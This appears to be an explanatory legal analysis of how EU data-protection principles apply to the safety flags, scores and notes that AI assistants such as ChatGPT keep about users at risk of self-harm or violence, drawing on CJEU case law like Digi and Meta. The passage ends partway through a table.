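# Purpose limitation and data minimization for the safety records AI assistants keep

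## What AI assistants keep for safety and the data-protection rules that apply

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep some records about their users for safety. These records help a company notice a user who may be suicidal, seems to be planning violence, or wants help with a weapon or with breaking into someone's computers. A safety record is any flag, score, note or stored conversation that a company keeps about a user or an account to detect or handle such risks. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, covers these records as it covers any other information about an identifiable person. A company may keep them only for a stated purpose, and may keep only as much data as that purpose requires, for only as long as it is required.

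Much of the difficulty in limiting safety records arises because companies often cannot judge each conversation on its own. A user might ask in one conversation how toxic a common chemical is and, three weeks later, how the ventilation in a particular building works. Many people have innocent reasons for asking either question, and a system that has discarded the first cannot detect a pattern when the second arrives. Signs of despair can also build up over a month of conversations, none of them alarming on its own. The system therefore has to retain some information between conversations, and that information is designed to show that a particular person seemed dangerous or unwell. It could seriously harm that person if an employer or insurer obtained it. ChatGPT's safety summaries about self-harm and violence are one attempt to keep such records short.

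In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), acknowledged the conflict between privacy and safety. He compared talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer and argued that the law should protect both equally, but he listed exceptions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and people might review the gravest cases, such as a threat to someone's life or a potential massive cybersecurity incident. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Medical confidentiality has exceptions too, but doctors do not usually use software to screen every consultation for them.

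### Four kinds of safety record

The stored conversation is the fullest of the four records. It contains everything the user typed, including much that is irrelevant to the risk and many details about other people who never consented (a sister's illness, a colleague's affair). The provider's reviewers can read it, and a court can order the provider to hand it over. The record of the words is rarely wrong, but the provider may attribute them to the wrong person on a shared family account, and a reviewer can mistake a short story for a plan. It is also the only record that anyone can use to check the other three.

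A flag is a label, such as "self-harm" or "weapons", that a classifier (a model that labels conversations by type or degree of risk) attaches to a conversation or an account. The flag takes up almost no space, yet it may reveal the most sensitive part of the exchange without its context. It is used mainly by other software, which may refuse a request, alert a reviewer or suspend the account. Mistakes are common because few users are at real risk. Suppose that one user in a thousand is at real risk and that a classifier is right 99% of the time, both about those users and about everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 990 of the 1,000 who are at risk and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are not, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem, and a company that keeps every flag keeps mostly false ones.

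A numerical score records a classifier's uncertainty, which a flag does not. If a classifier returns 0.55 for one conversation and 0.97 for another, the company can choose the score at which it acts and add up weak signals over time. With a higher threshold, it acts against fewer innocent users but misses more dangerous ones. A score discloses an inference about the user, something the user never said and may not know about. If the user complains, staff can see the number, but 0.55 gives them little to discuss, and the user has no statement to deny. Altman's announcement describes a similar system that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. When in doubt, OpenAI would apply the under-18 rules, and in some cases or countries it might ask for an identity document, which Altman called a privacy compromise for adults. An adult whose age the system misjudges may therefore have to hand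 over more personal data to correct a guess based on data the company already has.

Written notes hold less detail than a transcript but more than a label. A note such as "user described wanting to hurt a coworker" gives the reason for concern, which a label does not, but leaves out the rest of the conversation. Reviewers can read the note, and in some designs the assistant receives it as background to a later conversation, so an error in a note is worse than an error in a score. If the user was outlining a crime novel, the note still reads as fact, and the assistant may treat the user's next ambiguous remark as confirmation.

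A company's scores and notes about a user are the user's personal data, even if they are the company's own opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an examination script were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count when they relate to a person.

Safety records differ from the memory that many assistants keep for personalization, which stores details such as a user's diet, job or preferred programming language to make later answers more useful. Users can generally inspect that memory, delete entries and switch it off. Companies tend not to let users see or change safety records, because a record that its subject could switch off would be of little use against someone with bad intentions. Safety flags may therefore remain after a user clears the personalization memory. The same fact can be stored in both. For example,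 a user's remark about depression might lead an assistant to adopt a gentler tone and might also raise a risk score. The rules below apply separately to each use.

### The three principles

The first of the three GDPR principles that matter most here is purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. The company therefore has to decide beforehand what the data is for and tell people. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data-protection regulators until 2018, wrote in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* that a phrase like "IT-security purposes" is usually too vague without further detail. "Safety" alone is presumably too vague as well. Preventing a suicide, enforcing a ban on malware, training the next classifier and answering the police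 are different purposes, and a company that wants to use one record for all of them needs to account for each. A second use is sometimes lawful if it is close enough to the first, which was the issue in the Digi judgment.

The GDPR's data minimization principle, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. If a flag is enough to decide whether the assistant should show a crisis line, the company doesn't need a permanent copy of the transcript. But the word "adequate" means that a record can also contain too little. Article 5 separately requires accuracy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to see the data held about them and to have it corrected. Deleting the conversation protects the user's privacy, but it also removes the evidence a wrongly flagged user would need to contest the flag.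 The GDPR has no formula for balancing these concerns. One workable compromise is to keep the transcript for as long as the user can appeal and only the flag after that.

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose. After that it must delete the data or make it truly anonymous. The regulation sets no number of days, so each company has to derive a period from its purpose, and the periods can differ widely even within one company, as with Anthropic's retention periods of 30 days, two years and seven years. It is hard to derive a period from safety because no event ends a suspicion the way repayment ends a debt, and somebody can always argue that keeping the data for another year might help catch something.

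Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) note in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the Article 5 principles still apply after a person consents to a use of their data, so a user cannot waive them. They describe the GDPR as pushing companies to plan in advance how they will collect, use and destroy data. Article 5(2) also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR contains the same three principles, and California's consumer privacy law requires collection, use and retention to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose.

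### Controller and processor

The duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for the controller, on its instructions and under a contract that Article 28 prescribes. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that protections are meant to follow the data, so a controller must vet its service providers and limit by contract what they do with the data.

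With a private ChatGPT or Claude account, the provider is the controller because it decides what to store, what to scan for and when to delete. Roles are harder to assign in business use. If a hospital builds an assistant for patients on top of a provider's model, the hospital decides what the assistant is for and is the controller for the patients' conversations, while the provider answers prompts on the hospital's instructions as a processor. But the provider also wants to know, for its own reasons, whether anyone is using its model to plan an attack. Under Article 28(10), a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of some processing counts as a controller for that processing. The provider could therefore be a processor for the conversation and a controller for the flag that its classifier attached to it. It might avoid that result if the hospital instructs it to do the monitoring,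 although who actually decides matters more than the label in the contract.

The answer determines which organization the patient should ask for a copy or a deletion, and which one has to justify the flag. It also affects whether the provider may combine one hospital's flags with those from its other customers, which a processor could not decide to do.

### Legal bases

Having a good purpose is not enough. As Hoofnagle and colleagues put it, the GDPR presumes that data activities are illegal unless they have some sound basis, and Article 6(1) lists six:

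- Consent must be freely given and open to withdrawal, which makes it a poor fit for monitoring people who would rather not be monitored.
- Contract covers only the processing that is necessary to deliver the service the user signed up for.
- Legal obligation applies where EU or national law requires the company to keep or report something.
- Vital interests covers situations in which someone's life is at stake, and suits a call to an ambulance better than a standing file.
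- Public task is for work in the public interest, or under official authority, that has a foundation in law, and a private AI company will rarely qualify.
- Legitimate interests allows a company to pursue its own or someone else's interest if the processing is necessary and the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Most routine safety monitoring probably has to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. People can object to such monitoring under Article 21, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing or needs the data for legal claims.

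Some safety records must also satisfy Article 9, which forbids the use of special-category data, including data about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions, outside a closed list of exceptions. A flag for suicide risk very likely counts as health data. The Court of Justice held in *OT* (2022) that special-category data includes information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Legitimate interests is not among the exceptions. A company can seek explicit consent, or rely on a substantial public interest if it has a basis in EU or national law. It can invoke vital interests only where the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which does not describe most users in distress. Records kept to help a suicidal user may therefore have a weaker legal basis than records kept to catch a spammer. Article 10 similarly restricts the use of data about criminal offences,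 though it is less clear whether this covers flags based only on a company's suspicion of a crime.

### The Digital Omnibus

Some of these rules may change. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a companion text on the EU's AI Act is already in force, but the data-protection text is not. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the present GDPR applies until the two institutions agree. The Council's text, which the German site KIberblick summarizes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), contains a new Article 88bis that would let companies rely on legitimate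 interests to develop and operate AI systems, wording broad enough to cover classifiers and monitoring. KIberblick reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against users', but the privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause decides that balance in the companies' favor in advance. The proposed exception for special-category data is narrow. It covers incidental remnants in training data, which a company must delete on finding them if it can, so a self-harm flag that a classifier produces on purpose would seem to fall outside it. An earlier draft, which Agence Europe described in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, expressly excluded data collected through prompts from the exception for AI development. Another new article would treat pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, as non-personal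 for an outside recipient who cannot identify the person. That could matter if providers began to exchange flags about suspicious accounts, though the provider that runs the account would not benefit. The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and an access request is often the only way a user can find out that a flag exists.

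## ChatGPT's safety summaries about self-harm and violence

OpenAI's post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) first described safety summaries, which are short notes about risk in a user's earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. They cover self-harm (including suicide) and harm to others. OpenAI introduced them because a request can seem innocent when the model has no access to an earlier chat.

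### How the notes work

When a conversation contains something that might matter to safety later, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning may write a note. OpenAI reserves the notes for "rare, high-risk situations" but has published no threshold. Psychiatrists and psychologists from its Global Physicians Network, a group of clinicians who advise the company, helped it decide when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider that context.

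A user might write on Monday that he wants to hurt his former partner, then ask in a new chat on Thursday when the staff of a particular shop finish work. ChatGPT would probably answer as it would for anyone unless it had a safety summary of the first chat. With the summary, it may respond as OpenAI trained it to, by trying to calm him, withholding the details or steering him towards something safer.

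OpenAI says that its safety summaries are narrow in scope, that it keeps them only for a limited time, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. These limits match data minimization, storage limitation and purpose limitation quite closely, and OpenAI adds that the summaries are not a general long-term memory. But it does not say how many days it keeps them or define a serious concern, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows these limits. The limit on use is also looser than it sounds, because some part of the system must compare new conversations with the stored summaries to tell when one is relevant. OpenAI has not described that step.

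Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not turn off these safety uses, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. In temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, ChatGPT may still use information from earlier conversations for safety and security, even if the user has chosen an unpersonalized chat, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has since extended its use of earlier conversations. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, used the term "safety context" for a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations. A signal could be a note, but it could equally be a flag or a score. On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*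 (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI has not tied the pauses to safety summaries, but it cannot count these chats without keeping some record of them.

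### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in conversations that imitate high-risk situations. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

Only the results across conversations are direct evidence of the notes' effect, because within a single conversation ChatGPT usually has access to the earlier messages without them. Even those results may also reflect the extra training.

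OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the change. If the 52% figure for harm to others is a relative increase, the safe-response rate could have risen from 30% to about 46%, or from 60% to about 91%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier rate was at most 66% for harm to others and 72% for suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rates were at most 48% and 61%. Either way, ChatGPT used to fail at least a quarter of these tests, although OpenAI chose difficult cases and the failure rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

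OpenAI also graded the notes. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality. The average doesn't show how serious the factual errors were. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a small error, or that about one in six is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. The second possibility is much worse for a user whom ChatGPT treats as dangerous. OpenAI did not explain who or what did the grading, or whether the notes came from real users' conversations.

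The largest omission is the number of false alarms. OpenAI tested whether the notes made ordinary chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. But most everyday users presumably never have a note, so such a test can miss harm to the small share who have one by mistake. That share could still be many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported, not counting anyone a system flagged by mistake.

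*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of the US therapy company Grow Therapy use between sessions. A second model checks each message for danger. If it rates the risk high enough, it pauses the chat, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. Clinicians found that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company reset the thresholds, and the paper reports fewer needless interruptions with no loss in detecting genuine concerns, but it gives no error rates for either. The clinicians found the fault by reading conversations, including a random sample that the system had not flagged. OpenAI would need similar access to measure its own false alarms, so a strict policy of deleting transcripts would make ChatGPT's safety summaries harder to check.

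Outside testing can also reveal missed cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that its testers received no parental alerts after they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent. Parental alerts are a different feature from safety summaries, so this test did not measure the summaries, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable test of them.

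### What OpenAI has not disclosed

In the May announcement and the two help pages, OpenAI does not tell users:

- how long it stores a note, or whether deleting a chat also deletes a note about it;
- what triggers a note, or how many users have one;
- whether a temporary chat can lead to a new note;
- whether users can find out that a note exists, read it, correct it or delete it;
- whether staff can read the notes, or use them to suspend accounts or train models.

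The help pages give retention periods for some other records, but not for safety summaries. OpenAI can store temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons, and it can keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days as well. The clinicians' recommendations don't establish how long OpenAI stores the summaries either, because it may store a summary for longer than ChatGPT should consider it.

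### Suicide risk as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. Recital 35, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, includes "disease risk" and future health. A note that a user may be suicidal fits this definition fairly well, but one could object that it is only an inference. Suicidal thoughts are not a diagnosis, and the note may record only what the user asked.

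The Court of Justice's ruling in *OT*, on indirectly revealed facts, makes that objection hard to sustain. The head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organization had refused to file a declaration of interests that would have included a partner's name. An ethics commission would have published parts of the declaration online. The Court held that the name, though not sensitive in itself, was special-category data because readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

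*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose when Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with data about what users did on other websites and apps. The Court held that the ban in Article 9 applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. A mistaken note about suicide risk is therefore still health data. OpenAI's position is harder to defend than Meta's because its system is designed to detect that risk. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), about online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, the Court added that data can count as health data even if the conclusion it supports about a customer's health is only probable.

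This approach clearly applies to a note whose whole purpose is to record a risk of self-harm. Some lawyers think the approach is too broad, because almost any detail about a person can support a guess about their health or beliefs. That objection is reasonable for records like shopping lists.

Article 9 applies less clearly to notes about violence. A note about a threat against a neighbour reveals nothing about health unless it also mentions, for example, paranoia or heavy drinking. Without such details, OpenAI could try to rely on legitimate interests, though Article 10 would complicate this if the note alleges a crime. OpenAI would have good reason to keep the two kinds of note apart, because the Court held in *Meta* that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set.

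### Why consent and vital interests fit badly

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception to Article 9, but ChatGPT's memory settings give users no choice about safety uses. OpenAI could make consent a condition of having an account, but in *Meta* the Court held that users must be free to refuse particular data operations without having to give up the service entirely. OpenAI could still offer an opt-in for self-harm. Some people with recurrent depression might welcome a note that made ChatGPT more careful with them in a bad week, and could agree to it when they were well. But an opt-in would miss most of the people OpenAI wants to reach, and somebody planning an attack would decline it.

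The exception for vital interests does not cover people who can consent, and a distressed adult typing to a chatbot usually can, even if others doubt their judgment. In *Meta*, the Court also held that a commercial social network could not use the similar legal basis in Article 6 to process data in a purely abstract and preventive way to protect its users' lives. A note that OpenAI keeps in case of a later crisis is preventive. The exception might cover data that a company passes to an ambulance crew after a user has stopped responding.

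OpenAI also cannot easily use the health care exception, which requires a health professional or someone else under a duty of secrecy to be responsible for the data. OpenAI's clinicians advise on the design and do not treat the users.

That leaves substantial public interest, which needs a basis in EU or national law. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 provides one by allowing organizations to use special-category data without consent to protect children and adults at risk, if asking for consent would be unreasonable or would undermine the protection. Adults qualify only if they need care and support and cannot protect themselves because of those needs, so the provision would not cover every unhappy user. An EU country could pass a similar law with a maximum retention period and a duty to report false alarms. Without such a law or a real opt-in, OpenAI would struggle to justify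 keeping self-harm notes about people in the EU.

A safety summary is a new record that OpenAI's system writes without the user's request and may keep without the user's knowledge. ChatGPT also stores health data when a user discusses an illness and keeps the chat, but the user chose to write that message and can delete it. So this argument need not rule out storing such chats, and few people want to forbid that.

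### Accuracy and access

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The Court explained in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. Exam answers are supposed to show what the candidate knew at the time, so a candidate cannot use the right of correction to improve wrong ones. The candidate can, however, object if the examiners mixed up two scripts. Similarly, a user could challenge a note that attributes his brother's words to him. He would find it harder to challenge a judgment that his own words were worrying, although he could ask OpenAI to add his explanation.

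These notes also become less accurate over time. Someone who was suicidal in March may be well by June, and a note that still affects ChatGPT's answers then misrepresents them, even if it was true when it was written. A short retention period would therefore improve accuracy as well as privacy.

Under Article 15, users can ask for a copy of their data, including the safety notes, but they can't get the notes through the ordinary memory controls. OpenAI lets users read and correct a memory summary, delete individual memories and sometimes see which sources shaped an answer, though it warns that these sources may not include every factor. It lists no control for safety notes.

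Showing people these notes could reveal to an attacker what the system detects, and a person in crisis might be hurt to read that software has flagged them as a suicide risk. The GDPR allows a company to withhold details that would harm other people's rights, and national laws can restrict access further, for instance when disclosure could seriously harm someone's health. These limits call for a decision on each request rather than a blanket refusal.

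Research on ordinary assistant memory suggests what users would want to know about safety notes. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Memory saved them from explaining their needs repeatedly, but it also carried information about their disabilities into conversations where it did not belong. The participants wanted control over where the assistant used the information, where it had come from, how long the company kept it and who could see it. The paper also cites an analysis of ChatGPT memories from 80 users, 35% of whom had health information stored. The interview sample is small, and the study did not cover safety notes. Still, OpenAI could meet most of these wishes without letting anyone switch a note off, by showing each note's date, the conversation behind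 it and its expiry date.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a German credit agency's score for a woman whose loan application a lender had turned down. The agency argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

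OpenAI therefore could not avoid Article 22 merely by arguing that one model only writes a note and another chooses the answer. But the effect on the user must still be significant. The effect of a gentler tone or a helpline number almost certainly is not, and the effect of refusing a detail that the user can find elsewhere probably isn't either. Pausing an account without human review could have a significant effect, particularly on someone who depends on ChatGPT for work or because of a disability.

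If Article 22 applies, OpenAI can make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the user's explicit consent. If OpenAI relies on a contract or consent, it must let the user put their case to a person. If the decision uses health data, Article 22(4) requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest, so OpenAI would again face the difficulties with Article 9. Human review would take the decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer could actually change the result, and it would expose the user's conversation to another reader.

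### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook had faced many of these problems by November 2017, when it announced that software would scan posts, live videos and friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?", for signs of a user's suicidal intent. Trained reviewers examined the cases it found and could send the user information about support or ask emergency services to check on them. Facebook planned to offer the system everywhere except the EU. Josh Constine of TechCrunch attributed the exception to European rules on profiling people from sensitive information. The GDPR became enforceable six months later.

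Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach more than 3,500 people in a year. That figure does not show how many of them were in danger or were better off afterwards. Business Insider's Benjamin Goggin reported in 2019 that the software gave posts a score between 0 and 1, and that Facebook deleted the scores of people it considered not at risk after 30 days. The company did not tell him how long it kept higher scores.

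The legal scholar Mason Marks set out the main objections in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019). Hospitals that predict suicide must follow medical privacy and research rules, but American technology companies that made the same predictions mostly weren't bound by them. Marks warned that the predictions could reach advertisers or insurers, and that police might enter homes without a warrant, sometimes with violent results. Unnecessary hospitalization could also leave a person worse off. That year Ian Barnett and John Torous, who work on digital mental health, questioned why Facebook's project was not held to the standards of openness and ethical review expected of medical research.

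Facebook's defenders argued that failing to act also harms people. Norberto de Andrade and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, pointed out in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that contact with people who care can help prevent suicide and that the company was unusually well placed to arrange it. This is a serious argument for offering help, but a weaker one for keeping a record after the help has arrived or for withholding the system's error rates.

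Some of Marks's objections apply less to safety summaries. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may report imminent threats against other people to the police, but it was not referring self-harm cases to them when it published *Helping people when they need it most*. A mistaken self-harm note is therefore more likely to lead to an overcautious answer than to a police visit. The objections about secrecy and missing evidence apply fully. OpenAI also announced no exception for the EU in May, although its notes seem to raise the same Article 9 problem. Instagram, which Facebook owns, later tried a narrower approach in Europe. In 2020 it began to remove some self-harm posts there automatically, without the human reviewers who could alert emergency services elsewhere. This let it act on a post without having staff assess the person who wrote it.

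### Extending the notes to biology and cyber risks

OpenAI wrote in May that it might explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. There is a good case for doing so, because an attacker can divide a project into requests that each look acceptable. OpenAI's report on Astra lists this among the threats the company tries to counter. In July, OpenAI already had automated systems that looked for unsafe patterns across conversations, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). By September it had improved how its cyber safeguards handle context from across conversations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI has not disclosed whether any of this uses safety summaries.

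Cyber notes would be legally easier to defend in one respect, since an interest in software flaws is not health data. But they might not have the narrow scope that OpenAI promised. The phrase "a serious safety concern" could cover suicide, a pathogen and a stolen password, so a company could add new subjects for years without changing the wording. Each new subject needs its own purpose and evidence that notes are necessary for that purpose. Whether OpenAI could reuse existing self-harm notes for the new purpose would depend on the compatibility factors in Article 6(4).

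Different people would also be at risk of a false alarm. Security researchers and biologists ask about dangerous things as part of their jobs, often for months, and a note collecting those questions could make their normal work look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. In response, it offers trusted-access programs to legitimate users. Individual security researchers must verify their identity to join, much as an adult may have to after a wrong age estimate.

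## The Digi judgment on using stored data for a second purpose

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how to judge whether stored data may be used for a second purpose in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) (*Digi*). The case concerned ordinary customer records, but the same rules determine whether an AI company may reuse a note about suicide risk.

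### The forgotten test database

After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It made the copy to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete it. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security holes to report them, told Digi he had accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent one line of the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, offered him a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data-protection authority.

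The authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000). It found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation by keeping identifiable data for nearly 18 months without any purpose. Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest court asked the CJEU how to interpret the two principles.

On purpose limitation, the CJEU held that copying data into a new database is "further processing", even if the company collects nothing new. But it found that Digi's copying could be compatible with the original purpose. Errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for, so the tests were specifically linked to their contracts, and customers could expect a company to fix such errors. Nothing before the Court suggested that the data was sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone. The Budapest court still had to check the facts.

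Digi lost on storage limitation. A company may keep a test copy only for as long as it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi explained that it had left the data there through an oversight, but the Court held that this was irrelevant. Because purpose limitation and storage limitation both apply, a reuse that is lawful on the first day can become unlawful if the company keeps the data too long.

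The Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage, as the lawyer Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. In 2023 the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints, which also reflected Digi's poor security. Digi's website had a fixable flaw that had been known for nine years.

An AI company that copies flagged chats to test a new classifier is in much the same position. It must delete the copy when the tests end, even if it may still keep the originals. This rule is harder to apply to training. Companies including Anthropic train safety models on flagged chats, and a company could argue that it will always need the examples for the next version. But the Court tied storage to "those tests" and "those errors", which suggests that a company may keep the copy only for a specific piece of work. *The CJEU Delves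 into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022), a case note, calls this "granular necessity" in its subtitle.

### What makes a purpose specific

A new purpose can be compared with the old one only if the company has stated the old one clearly. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) is still the fullest guidance on how much detail the company must give. The opinion does not bind courts, and it interprets the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the directive's wording on purposes almost unchanged.

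Under the Working Party's test, the description of a purpose must let people tell which uses it covers and which it doesn't. "Marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail without more detail. How much detail is needed depends on the setting. A boutique that posts a yearly catalogue to 200 customers can state its purpose in a line, but a retailer that profiles shoppers across Europe has to disclose how it does so. An AI provider that scans private conversations is much closer to the retailer. If its notice said only that it keeps data "for safety", users could not tell whether that included informing their parents. Users could tell if the notice said that the provider records signs of suicide risk so that the assistant can respond more carefully for the next 60 days.

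A longer notice is not necessarily better. The Article 29 Working Party warned that legalistic descriptions can work as disclaimers instead of informing anyone. A vague notice does not give a company more freedom either. If the notice is unclear or does not match what the company does, regulators should work out the purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

### The five factors

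A company that wants to use data for a different purpose can ask for consent, or rely on an EU or national law that permits the new use. Otherwise, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider at least five things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is special-category data or concerns criminal offences;
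- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The CJEU said these factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and keep the new use within people's legitimate expectations. The regulation has no formula for weighing them. The Budapest court took a lenient view, and Halász concludes from this that satisfying even one factor may be enough. That can't be right as a general rule, because a company could then encrypt a note about suicide and use it to sell advertising. The Working Party's more sensible approach weighs the factors together, so good safeguards can make up for a somewhat weak link between the purposes but not for a missing one.

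A use that passes the compatibility test can still be unlawful on other grounds. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is stricter. Its *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* tells companies to also identify a lawful basis for the new purpose and to meet the extra conditions for special-category data. A note about suicide risk is health data, so compatibility would not resolve the Article 9 problems that ChatGPT's safety summaries raise.

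### One note and five possible uses

Suppose a 16-year-old tells an assistant in March that she is thinking about suicide. The provider states in its notice that it records such remarks so the assistant can show a crisis line and a reviewer can check the response. In June, the provider considers using this record to give her gentler answers, alert a parent, train a detection model, suspend her account or choose advertisements for her.

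Gentler answers have the closest link to the original purpose, because they protect the same person from the same danger. (If the notice had mentioned later conversations, gentler answers would be part of the original purpose and the provider could skip the test.) An alert to a parent is also meant to protect the user, but it sends the information to somebody new. Training a detection model mainly protects other users. It resembles Digi's repairs because the provider is improving the system that produced the note, but Digi was restoring a service to the customers whose data it copied. Suspending the account probably serves to enforce the provider's rules or reduce its liability, and advertising has no link to the user's safety.

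The context also counts against suspension. A teenager who confides in an assistant may expect help but would hardly expect the provider to use her words against her. The Working Party described a company that installs a security camera at its entrance and then uses the recordings to show that a receptionist is neglecting the telephone, and a bus company that uses drivers' breathalyser tests to check whether they arrive on time. It considered both uses likely to be incompatible with the original purpose because the employer had used a safety measure for discipline. An alert to a parent would surprise the girl less if the provider had explained it to both of them when they linked their accounts.

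The data is health information about a child, which weighs against all five uses. It also makes *Digi* a weaker precedent for the training, because the Court relied partly on there being no sign that the data in that case was sensitive.

The uses differ most in their consequences. A mistakenly gentle answer does little harm, although months of guarded replies could annoy someone who has recovered. An alert might save her life, or it might expose her to a violent parent. Suspension could cut her off from support she relies on and make her say less next time. The Working Party describes a job applicant who failed a medical examination for one government department and was turned down by another two years later because of the same result. It considered that reuse incompatible, partly because nobody would expect an old result to be reused this way. Suspending her in June would similarly treat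 her state in March as current. On advertising, the Working Party discusses a shop whose software inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant. Her father found out after advertisements for baby products began to arrive.

Safeguards matter most for the training. The provider could remove names and other identifying details, set a deletion date, and keep the training data away from anyone who makes decisions about accounts. The Working Party calls this last measure functional separation. For an alert, a trained person could check whether the danger is current and whether the parent is safe to contact. An appeal would make suspension fairer, but suspension would still lack a link to the original purpose.

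| Use in June | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler answers | Compatible | A much older note, or answers that withhold ordinary help |
| Alert to a parent | Compatible if she seems to be in danger now | No recent warning signs, or reason to fear the parent |
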